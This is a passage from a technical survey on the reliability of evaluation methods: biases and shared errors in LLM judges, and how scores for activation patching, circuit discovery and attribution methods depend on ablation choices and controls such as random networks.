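To find out whether similarity affects grading, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity (CAPA) to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the open-ended answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84.

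Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. In one case, the judge Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The study is observational, and Goel and colleagues say that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. Still, one would expect this result from judges that can check answers only against their own.

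Shared mistakes are not enough to identify their cause. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items of one dataset, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. But errors can also cluster because some items are harder than others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of LLM judges correlated with those of a different kind of judging model, and that errors also correlated across vendors. Possible causes include reading the rubric too literally, conventions that the rubric left out, similar training, and a reluctance to give top marks, but the data could not separate them. The remedy depends on the cause, since a clearer rubric would help with the first two and a different judge might help with the others.

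An evaluator can also check whether models agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the problems revealed in 100 school mathematics students' dialogues. Measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, the models' agreement with one another was between 0.755 and 0.781, but their agreement with the human consensus on the same items was only 0.524 to 0.597. Such a gap is reason to suspect that the models share a reading of the task that people don't.

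### A test that needs no labels

All these measures need correct answers or human labels. Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that detects some shared mistakes without either. They studied 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical entailment and the sentiment of film reviews. *False agreement* is the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

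The test uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and the evaluator can tell this without knowing which claim is false. The rate at which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because their rate of false agreement can't be lower.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. The test can't count these pairs as mistakes. If both models flip, their verdicts are consistent and look exactly like agreement on the truth.

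No method that uses only the models' verdicts can distinguish a correct agreement from a shared flip. Gorbett and colleagues prove this by imagining that the true and false claims in a pair are swapped. The verdicts stay the same, but a correct agreement becomes a shared flip.

With the models' ordinary yes-or-no outputs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But many models tended to answer yes to everything, which produces contradictions that are easy to detect. After a correction for this tendency, the range was 30% to 78%.

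Gorbett and colleagues also tested *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. They trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. With one type of probe, the floor accounted for only 5% of the false agreement on the reading comprehension questions, while shared flips made up 73%. The test therefore detects least when the graders are most consistent, so a low floor is not evidence that they share few mistakes.

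A developer who wants to use the test also has to write the opposing claims. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will count as sharing a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues left out the dataset of popular misconceptions because its answers don't come in logically opposed pairs.

### Why another family made little difference

Evaluators often choose a judge from a different model family to avoid shared mistakes. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that this made errors less correlated but lowered false agreement by less than one percentage point. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

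The two terms of the joint-error formula explain the small effect. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these less accurate models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them, the first type of probe gives a fairer comparison:

| Part of false agreement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
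| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

About half of the false agreement comes from how often the models are wrong, and changing the judge's model family doesn't reduce that half. Even if the new judge's errors had been independent, about 5% of false claims would still have passed both models. Changing family reduced the other half by about a fifth. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size, they found no clear benefit, although this left few pairs to compare.

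Accuracy affected false agreement more than correlation did. Reading the models' verdicts with probes instead of from their outputs lowered false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely by reducing errors overall. Choosing models only for low correlation can backfire. On the reading comprehension questions, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair. Its models were weaker, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of being different.

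Recent commercial models show a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports error correlations among 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of subjects, the average correlation was 0.528 within model families and 0.459 across them. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the share of questions that both get wrong would be about 5.8% at a correlation of 0.528 and 5.1% at 0.459.

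### When the judge reads the candidate's own text

Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written. In an ordinary evaluation, the judge reads the candidate's own text, including its style and arguments, and may be more likely to accept a mistake when the reasoning resembles its own. Gorbett and colleagues did not test this setting, but they note that errors may be more correlated in it.

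In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Each model solved the problems, then marked solutions from itself, other models in its family and models in other families as correct or incorrect. Among the 21 models with full training, those that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

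Lu and colleagues also measured how much a judge helps as a filter by subtracting the accuracy of all the solutions from the accuracy of those the judge accepts. The gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when they checked work by models from other families. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of judges from other families, because a strong model that checks itself starts with mostly correct solutions. That leaves little room for improvement, and the remaining mistakes may be hard for any judge to catch. Jin and colleagues adjusted for this difficulty and still found that models favoured their own mistakes, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

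A further analysis by Lu and colleagues suggests that model family is only a rough guide. They measured how similar different models' solutions were in wording and content. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more of each other's wrong solutions the models accepted, both within and across families. A judge from another developer may therefore offer little protection if it writes much like the candidate.

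The type of task may help to explain why these results differ from Gorbett and colleagues'. Filtering worked best for mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge can check the steps of a solution even if it could not have found that solution. It helped less with questions that depend on recalling facts, because checking such an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. Many claims in Gorbett and colleagues' datasets also depend on recalling facts, and if both models have learned the same misconception, it makes little difference who trained them.

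Using a judge from another family is therefore reasonable for written solutions, especially in mathematics, but it helps much less with factual claims. It also doesn't protect against links through training data. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, the students were Mistral and Qwen models and the judges were GPT, Gemini and LLaMA models. Every judge came from a different family than the student it graded, yet most pairs of judges showed a strong bias towards their own students.

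A small labelled sample is a better basis for choosing a judge. The evaluator has each possible judge mark some of the candidate's wrong and right answers, then compares how many wrong answers each judge passes and how many right answers it rejects. If a judge passes 30% of 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on that rate is about 9 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to rule out a judge that passes half. If the evaluator can't get labels, a judge from another model family is a sensible default, as long as it is about as accurate as the alternatives and did not help write the candidate's training data.

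## Scoring patching and circuit-finding methods with interventions

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network computes its output, so interpretability researchers rarely have correct answers to check their methods' results against. They usually score a method by intervening on the network, and many of the methods also work by intervening. Whether this overlap inflates the score depends on what the researchers want to claim.

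### Checking an estimate against the measurement

A standard test sentence in this field is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on this sentence and on a corrupted version with other names, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Researchers usually measure the output as the difference between the model's logits (raw scores) for two names. Each component needs its own run, so testing a large model this way is slow.

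Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

One gradient calculation covers all the components, but the estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation. Suppose the output is the square of an activation, and the swap raises the activation from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The gradient at the starting point is 2 and the activation rises by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4.

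Activation patching is the right grader for the claim that attribution patching approximates it. Both methods use the same corrupted input and output measure, but this doesn't inflate the score, because these choices define the quantity that attribution patching is supposed to estimate.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, made this comparison for two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They corrupted the instructions in several ways, such as changing "left" to "right" or deleting the text. They estimated each layer's effect with attribution patching and measured the effect in some layers with activation patching. The estimates and measurements correlated at 0.946 in one model, GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 in the other, π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5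 were especially poor for reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching gave effects near zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097.

Researchers who rely on attribution patching therefore need to check it on the model they are studying. Even a correlation of 0.946 supports only a limited conclusion, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every action with the one demonstrated for the original instruction. Their measurements show where language influences the action, but not whether the robot model interprets that language correctly.

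Researchers can also correct the estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the swap. They add a term for the curvature of that response, which supplies the missing 4 in the example above. They measured the error on the five most important components as a share of the range of true effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction cut this error from 19.8% to 3.5% on completing sentences with a name. For factual recall in Gemma 2 9B, it cut the error only from 60.8% to 56.9%.

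Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct attribution patching's estimates using activation patching itself. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction, so they measure a small sample of components exactly and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

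When this method is scored against activation patching, the components it measured have no error by construction, so a method that measured every component would get a perfect score without estimating anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare their method with a baseline that uses the same budget for exact measurements but makes no corrections. Their method had 17% to 26% less error than this baseline on three tasks in Gemma 2 9B.

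### Accurate effects do not add up to a circuit

Agreement with activation patching can't establish the stronger claim that a method finds the mechanism behind a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components do not imply that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on many components together.

For example, suppose two components back each other up, so either can supply the name "Mary" alone. Ablating one changes nothing because the other takes over, so activation patching gives both an effect of zero. A perfect estimate of these effects would also be zero for both. A circuit built from the components with the largest effects would leave both out and fail. Checking the estimates against activation patching wouldn't reveal this mistake, because activation patching also gives both components zero.

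The claim that a method accurately estimates patching effects is easy to confuse with the claim that it finds the circuit, because researchers use similar words for both. Zhang and Wang report that their correction improves "circuit recovery". On a number-comparison task in GPT-2, it raised the overlap between their method's top five attention heads and activation patching's top five from 70.1% to 83.2%. This is good evidence that the estimates became more accurate, but it would be evidence about the circuit only if the circuit consisted of the heads with the largest individual effects.

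The same study shows that the two goals can conflict. GIM, another gradient-based method, is designed to produce faithful circuits. When Zhang and Wang scored it on the effects of single components, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They don't consider this a failure, since GIM was built for a different purpose.

### How the choice of ablation favours a circuit

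A circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation behind the score, so a search that uses the same ablation has an advantage.

Suppose the output on some prompt is the sum of contributions from three components, A, B and C. A adds 4 and B adds 3, but their contributions average zero across prompts. C adds 5 on every prompt. The full output is 12, and a researcher wants the best circuit with two components.

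| Circuit | Output under mean ablation | Output under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 (100%) | 7 (58%) |
| A and C | 9 (75%) | 9 (75%) |
| B and C | 8 (67%) | 8 (67%) |

C's average is 5, so mean ablation leaves its contribution in place even when C is outside the circuit. A search that uses mean ablation therefore returns A and B, while one that uses zero ablation returns A and C. Each circuit scores higher than the other when it is scored with the ablation used to find it.

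Both circuits are valid answers to different questions. Under zero ablation, C's constant contribution counts as part of the behaviour, while under mean ablation it counts as background. Some of the advantage of matching ablations therefore comes from a difference in what the researcher is asking.

In a real network, some of the advantage can also be inflated, because a circuit may work well with the replacement signals by chance. A search that compares thousands of possible circuits tends to keep such circuits, just as a system that picks the best of 16 outputs tends to pick one that the grader overrates.

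*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed in 2024 how much such choices matter. It lists six of them:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, called edges
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate at every word position or only some
- whether to destroy a signal or restore it
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

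The paper compares seven earlier studies, and no two of them made the same six choices.

The best-known circuit in GPT-2, for the name task, originally scored 87%, meaning it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. When three researchers changed the ablation, the score rose above 100% under some choices and fell below 0% under others. The version they consider closest to the original hypothesis ablates edges at specific word positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it doesn't count as a success.

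Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also gives a case where matching the ablations turned a poor result into a perfect one. In a tiny model with a built-in mechanism, one edge carries only information about word positions. This information is the same for every prompt, so replacing it with the signal from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros (zero ablation) destroys it. An earlier study tested three search methods that used resampling, but scored them against a list of the edges needed under zero ablation. None of them fully recovered the list. When the list instead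 contained the edges needed under resampling, edge-level versions of all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### A standard metric with a fixed ablation

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark that fixes most of these choices, so that researchers can compare search methods on equal terms. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and all the ablations used for scoring take their signals from it. If m is the logit difference between the right answers to the two prompts, a circuit's faithfulness is:

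faithfulness = (m of circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of full model − m with everything ablated)

If m is 3 for the full model, −3 with everything ablated and 1.5 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on this measure.

A search method can usually return circuits of any size, and larger ones tend to score higher. MIB therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and plots the results as a curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and it is higher for methods that find components which help the model do the task. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1. It measures how closely the circuits follow the full model, including the effects of components that hurt performance, and a lower value means a closer match.

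Mueller and colleagues tested edge attribution patching with several kinds of ablation in the search. Counterfactual ablation gave lower, and so better, distance scores than mean ablation in all 11 combinations of model and task. For the name task in GPT-2, the distance was 0.03 with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation, and 0.75 for random circuits. They say this is expected, partly because a search with counterfactual ablation more closely resembles the evaluation. They also think counterfactual ablation isolates the difference between the two prompts more precisely, which would be a real advantage.

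Their scores can't separate these two explanations, because every distance score uses counterfactual ablation. Another result suggests that the resemblance matters. For a single model with a built-in mechanism, they scored the methods without ablation, by comparing edges with the known circuit. The counterfactual version scored 0.73 out of 1, slightly below the mean version at 0.78. A fuller test would find circuits with each kind of ablation and score every circuit with each kind. If each search did best under its own ablation, as in the three-component example, the ranking of methods would depend on which ablation the evaluator chose.

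MIB also has a private test set, which prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test prompts. The private set doesn't remove this advantage, because the ablation is the same on new prompts.

The benchmark also supports the warning about single effects. When Mueller and colleagues built circuits for Qwen 2.5 on the name task, the distance was 0.49 using exact measurements of each edge's effect, but only 0.15 using attribution patching's rough estimates. The comparison isn't quite fair, because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples for it. They also point out that testing each edge separately, as exact patching does, may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. More accurate estimates can still help, since Zhang and Wang report that their corrected estimates improved faithfulness scores on MIB.

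### When the more faithful circuit is worse

In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the better one. They compared only circuits of equal size, so a circuit couldn't score higher just by keeping more of the network. Four of their tasks use language models in which researchers had already found circuits: the name task, completing a year that must be later than another, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. Ten more tasks use small models with built-in mechanisms.

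They first worked without search methods, taking each known circuit and replacing anywhere from one part to 75% of the circuit with parts from outside it. They then scored every version's faithfulness on 100 prompts under resampling, mean and zero ablation.

To decide which circuit was really better, they used a behavioural test on 100 other prompts. It measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For the year task, it measures how often the completed year is later than the first. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the behavioural test. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits:

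| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Zero ablation was no better than chance on the year task, since choosing at random would also misrank about half the pairs. In the pairs that zero ablation misranked on this task, the circuit with the higher faithfulness scored on average 25.5 percentage points lower on the behavioural test.

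Most misrankings under resampling were much smaller, with a median loss of 1 percentage point across the four tasks. The behavioural test ran each of its 100 prompts with three sources of replacement signals, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 1 point is three answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues counted every difference, however small, so some of these misrankings are probably noise. But 333 of the 2,879 had losses of at least 5 points, which is harder to explain by chance. Under zero ablation, about two thirds of the misrankings were that large.

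The researchers then compared circuits found by four search methods. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and EAP-IG is a more accurate version that averages gradients over several steps. ACDC removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, and Edge-SP trains a mask that decides which edges to keep. These are the misranking rates for the four language-model tasks together:

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
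|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Under resampling, the rates are two to five times the typical rate for the altered circuits, probably because circuits from one search method are often similar in quality and so harder to rank. Picking the wrong circuit usually made little difference, with an average loss of between 0.9 and 2 points.

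Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness from the whole output distribution, from logits and from probabilities. All three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between the search methods' circuits on these tasks. Agreement between the scores is weak evidence that a circuit is better, because all three come from the same ablated run and any distortion from the ablation affects them all.

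Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs when the signals around it are replaced. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a point. They then restored some of the full model's original signals at the same places outside both circuits and rescored the pairs. This reversed 96 of the 100 errors, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring signals at about 5% of the possible locations was enough.

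Each pair counted as a success if any of up to 50 sets of locations worked, so the 96% doesn't measure how often a typical restoration would work. The successful set also had to work on new prompts, which makes a lucky fit less likely. The result supports context distortion as a cause of these errors, but it doesn't provide a better metric, because a restored signal may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself.

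### Why resampling looks best

The behavioural test has the same problem that the study investigates. A circuit can't run alone, so something has to replace the rest of the network, and Geng and colleagues always used resampling. When they also measured faithfulness under resampling, the score and the behavioural test used the same ablation, so a circuit that happens to work well with signals from other prompts would do well on both.

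In the three-component example, a behavioural test based on mean ablation would rank A and B first, while one based on zero ablation would rank A and C first. Each test would agree with faithfulness measured under the same ablation, so either ablation would look perfect when judged by a test that also uses it.

The shared ablation doesn't guarantee that resampling will perform best. When Geng and colleagues compared the original name circuit with its altered versions, zero ablation misranked 3.9% of the pairs and resampling 4.4%. There is also an independent reason to prefer resampling. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* notes that resampled signals stay closer to those the network normally produces, while zeros can be far outside that range. The study can't show how much of resampling's advantage comes from this and how much from the shared ablation, but repeating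 the behavioural test under mean and zero ablation would help to separate the two.

The shared ablation biased the test towards resampling, which weakens the study's case that resampling is the best choice. But it strengthens the case for the other main finding, that faithfulness under resampling can favour a worse circuit, because this happened even though the test used the same ablation. Neither finding shows which circuit contains the real mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without computing them in the same way.

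### Deletion and insertion scores

The same problem affects methods that explain a model's output by giving each input pixel or word an importance score. Researchers often evaluate these methods with the deletion and insertion metrics. The deletion metric removes the highest-scoring features first and tracks how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. The insertion metric starts with every feature removed, restores the highest-scoring ones first, and tracks how quickly the confidence rises. Both metrics need a value to replace each removed feature.

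Suppose a model adds up the brightness of its pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. If two pixels have brightness 0.1 and 0.9, replacing each with black changes the output by 0.1 and 0.9 respectively, so the bright pixel ranks as more important. Replacing them with white reverses the ranking. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a dark dog. If black stands for a missing pixel, removing the dog changes little, and explanations that do well on the metric often leave the dog out.

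Many explanation methods use their own replacement value. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up the model's gradients between a baseline input and the real one. For the brightness model, the score it gives each pixel is exactly the change in output from replacing that pixel with its baseline value. If the deletion metric uses the same baseline, the method has already calculated what the metric will measure.

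Hsieh and colleagues tested this with integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution when it is added to different sets of other features. They gave both methods a baseline of zero and varied the value the metrics used. Both methods scored much better when that value was close to zero than when it was 0.75, 1 or random. A variant of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines was much more stable.

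They also evaluated a method of their own, which looks for features where small, deliberately chosen changes alter the model's answer. It came first on a metric based on the same kind of changes, which they admit is unsurprising because they designed the method to do well on that metric. They therefore also scored it by deletion and insertion with random replacement values, and it came first in five of six comparisons. This is better evidence but not fully independent, because by their own account, optimizing for their metric also tends to improve deletion and insertion scores.

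*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two metrics for text that remove words at random by setting the vectors that represent them (their embeddings) to zero. One metric keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and gives a method a better score if the output stays the same. The other removes each word with that probability and gives a better score if the output changes. A method that gave every word an importance score of 0.9 would tend to do well on both without identifying any important words, because it would keep 90% of the text in the first test and remove 90% in the second.

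Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep or remove the same expected share of the words. The metrics still remove words by zeroing them, and one of the methods they compare, Value Zeroing, also measures a word's importance by zeroing its representation inside the model.

A method that zeroed exactly what the metric zeroes would be very hard to beat, because it would already have tried removing each word and would always pick the best single one. If the effects of removing different words were additive, its whole ranking would be the best possible. Value Zeroing is close to this, but it zeroes a word's representation within the network, while the metrics zero the word's embedding at the input.

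An evaluator could replace words with plausible alternatives from another language model instead of zeroing them. This would reduce Value Zeroing's advantage but could give one to ReAGent, which uses such replacements to calculate its scores.

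## Checking interpretability scores against known mechanisms and random networks

Researchers can check an interpretability method in two other ways that don't require a neutral metric. They can test the method on a network whose mechanism they built themselves, or run the method and the metric together on random networks, which have learned nothing.

### Networks with a built-in mechanism

The tool Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Researchers then know which components carry out each step, but most of the weights and activations are zero, which is very unlike a trained network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained by gradient descent to follow a known mechanism. Eighty-five follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version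 of the circuit for the name task.

Gupta and colleagues first match each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a new network. The new network has spare attention heads, so part of it lies outside the circuit. They then train it with *interchange interventions*, which swap in activations from another input, as resampling does. The training has three goals:

- In a normal run, the new network gives the right answer.
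- Swapping a matched component's activation changes the output in the same way as the corresponding swap in the compiled network.
- Swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit leaves the answer right.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had only the first two goals, which a network can meet even if components outside the intended circuit can affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the matched component holds 3x. Two spare components both hold x, and the network adds the first to its output and subtracts the second. They cancel in a normal run and whenever a swap changes only the matched component, so the network meets both goals. But if x is 1 and a swap gives the first spare component a value of 2, the output becomes 6 instead of 5. The third goal rules this out. Gupta and colleagues found that without it, components outside the intended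 circuit often affected the output.

They score a search method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the built-in circuit above a random one from outside it. Suppose a method ranks five connections, and the two that belong to the circuit come first and third. It has ordered five of the six pairs correctly, so it scores 0.83. Guessing would score about 0.5. This calculation involves no ablation, so working well with particular replacement signals doesn't raise a circuit's score.

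On 16 of these models, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found no significant difference between the two methods. ACDC also beat EAP but did not differ significantly from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC and EAP-IG are equally good on these tasks, but 16 models are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

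### Limits of built-in mechanisms

InterpBench models resemble trained networks more closely than compiled models do. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained model. But each InterpBench model is tiny and performs a single task, so an interpretability method that works on these models may not work on large language models.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find these simple circuits won't find complicated ones. This inference is doubtful for methods that use gradients. The models' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every intervention test on the validation data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients could explain the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing. If so, those results reflect an unusual training procedure and don't show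 how the methods perform on ordinary networks.

The training also shares an operation with some of the methods under test. It rewards a network when swaps inside the circuit change the output and swaps elsewhere do not, and ACDC looks for the same pattern when it intervenes on connections. Networks trained in the ordinary way may not have this pattern.

Even with a built-in circuit, which components appear to matter depends partly on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their checks with mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation some components outside it did too. They say this may mean that the circuits aren't entirely true, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable. The training does allow a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output, like component C in the earlier three-component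 example, because swapping a constant changes nothing.

Compiled networks avoid this overlap because Tracr sets their weights without interventions. A method that recovers the circuit in both kinds of network is therefore more convincing than a method tested on only one kind.

### Random networks as a control

A saliency map shows how important each pixel in an image is to a model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained a second model to memorise shuffled labels for the training images, and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in these tests can't explain what the model learned.

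Plain gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

Randomizing the model's weights scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but the outline of the object remained visible. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. For a white digit on a black background with a black baseline, every background pixel scores zero in any model, so the digit always stands out.

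These checks compare explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to scores. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis then found "brain activity" related to the emotions in the photographs. The proposed test for interpretability methods works as follows:

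1. Run the method on the real network and record its score.
2. Create B random networks with the same architecture.
3. Run the whole method again on each random network, including any search or training, and record the scores.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the real one.
5. Calculate the p-value as (1 + count) / (B + 1).

Suppose a method scores 0.82 on the real network and 0.82 or more on exactly one of 20 random networks. The p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the method had scored below 0.82 on all 20, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 random networks. If the real network is no different from the random ones, the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, however few random networks the researcher uses.

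Detecting a shared mechanism requires rerunning the whole method on the random networks. If the search tends to find circuits that suit the metric's ablation, it can do so in random networks too, and their scores will also rise. Scoring the original circuit on the random networks would not reveal this, because the search never fitted that circuit to them.

The score also has to be meaningful for a random network, which is hard to ensure with faithfulness. The denominator in MIB's formula is close to zero when a network can't do the task, so small changes can produce very large scores. Kullback–Leibler divergence can be low for almost any circuit, because a random network may give nearly the same output for every input, which is easy to reproduce.

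*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) marks a score as invalid when the denominator of its formula is too small. It also offers a control that compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size in the same network. If the circuit scores 0.82 and the random ones average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the circuit is 5.2 standard deviations above their average. This shows that the search did better than chance on the metric, but a search that merely exploits the metric would do so too.

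### What the control found for probes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates the test on linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random networks.

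The other layers may still contain the information. The words themselves carry a lot of information about sentiment and grammar, and much of it remains after a pass through random layers. The control separates what training added from what was already in the input.

A third experiment used a small language model, Pythia 160M, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers predicted the coordinates significantly better than the random ones.

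The paper concludes that the model learns to represent space beyond what its embeddings contain. Showing this would require the trained layers to explain more than the embeddings do. Explaining more than the random layers isn't enough, because layers that only copied the embeddings would also do that, explaining 45%.

### Learned alignments

Some methods train part of the explanation on the same metric that scores it, which makes their scores especially hard to interpret. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS). Researchers can use DAS when they suspect that a network follows a certain algorithm but don't know where it stores the algorithm's variables.

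They illustrate it with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes only if both are 1. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and checks whether both are 1. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and we replace the algorithm's first variable with its value from another run where both inputs were 1. The algorithm now holds 1 and 1, so its answer changes from no to yes. If the network follows the algorithm, the corresponding swap inside the network should change its answer too. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

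The network has two hidden neurons and outputs yes when their values add up to more than 1.8. The values are −0.34 and 0.94 in the first run and 0.60 and 1.28 in the second. Replacing the first neuron's value in the first run with its value from the second gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still no and the test fails.

But the network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of both. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the answer is yes, as the algorithm predicts.

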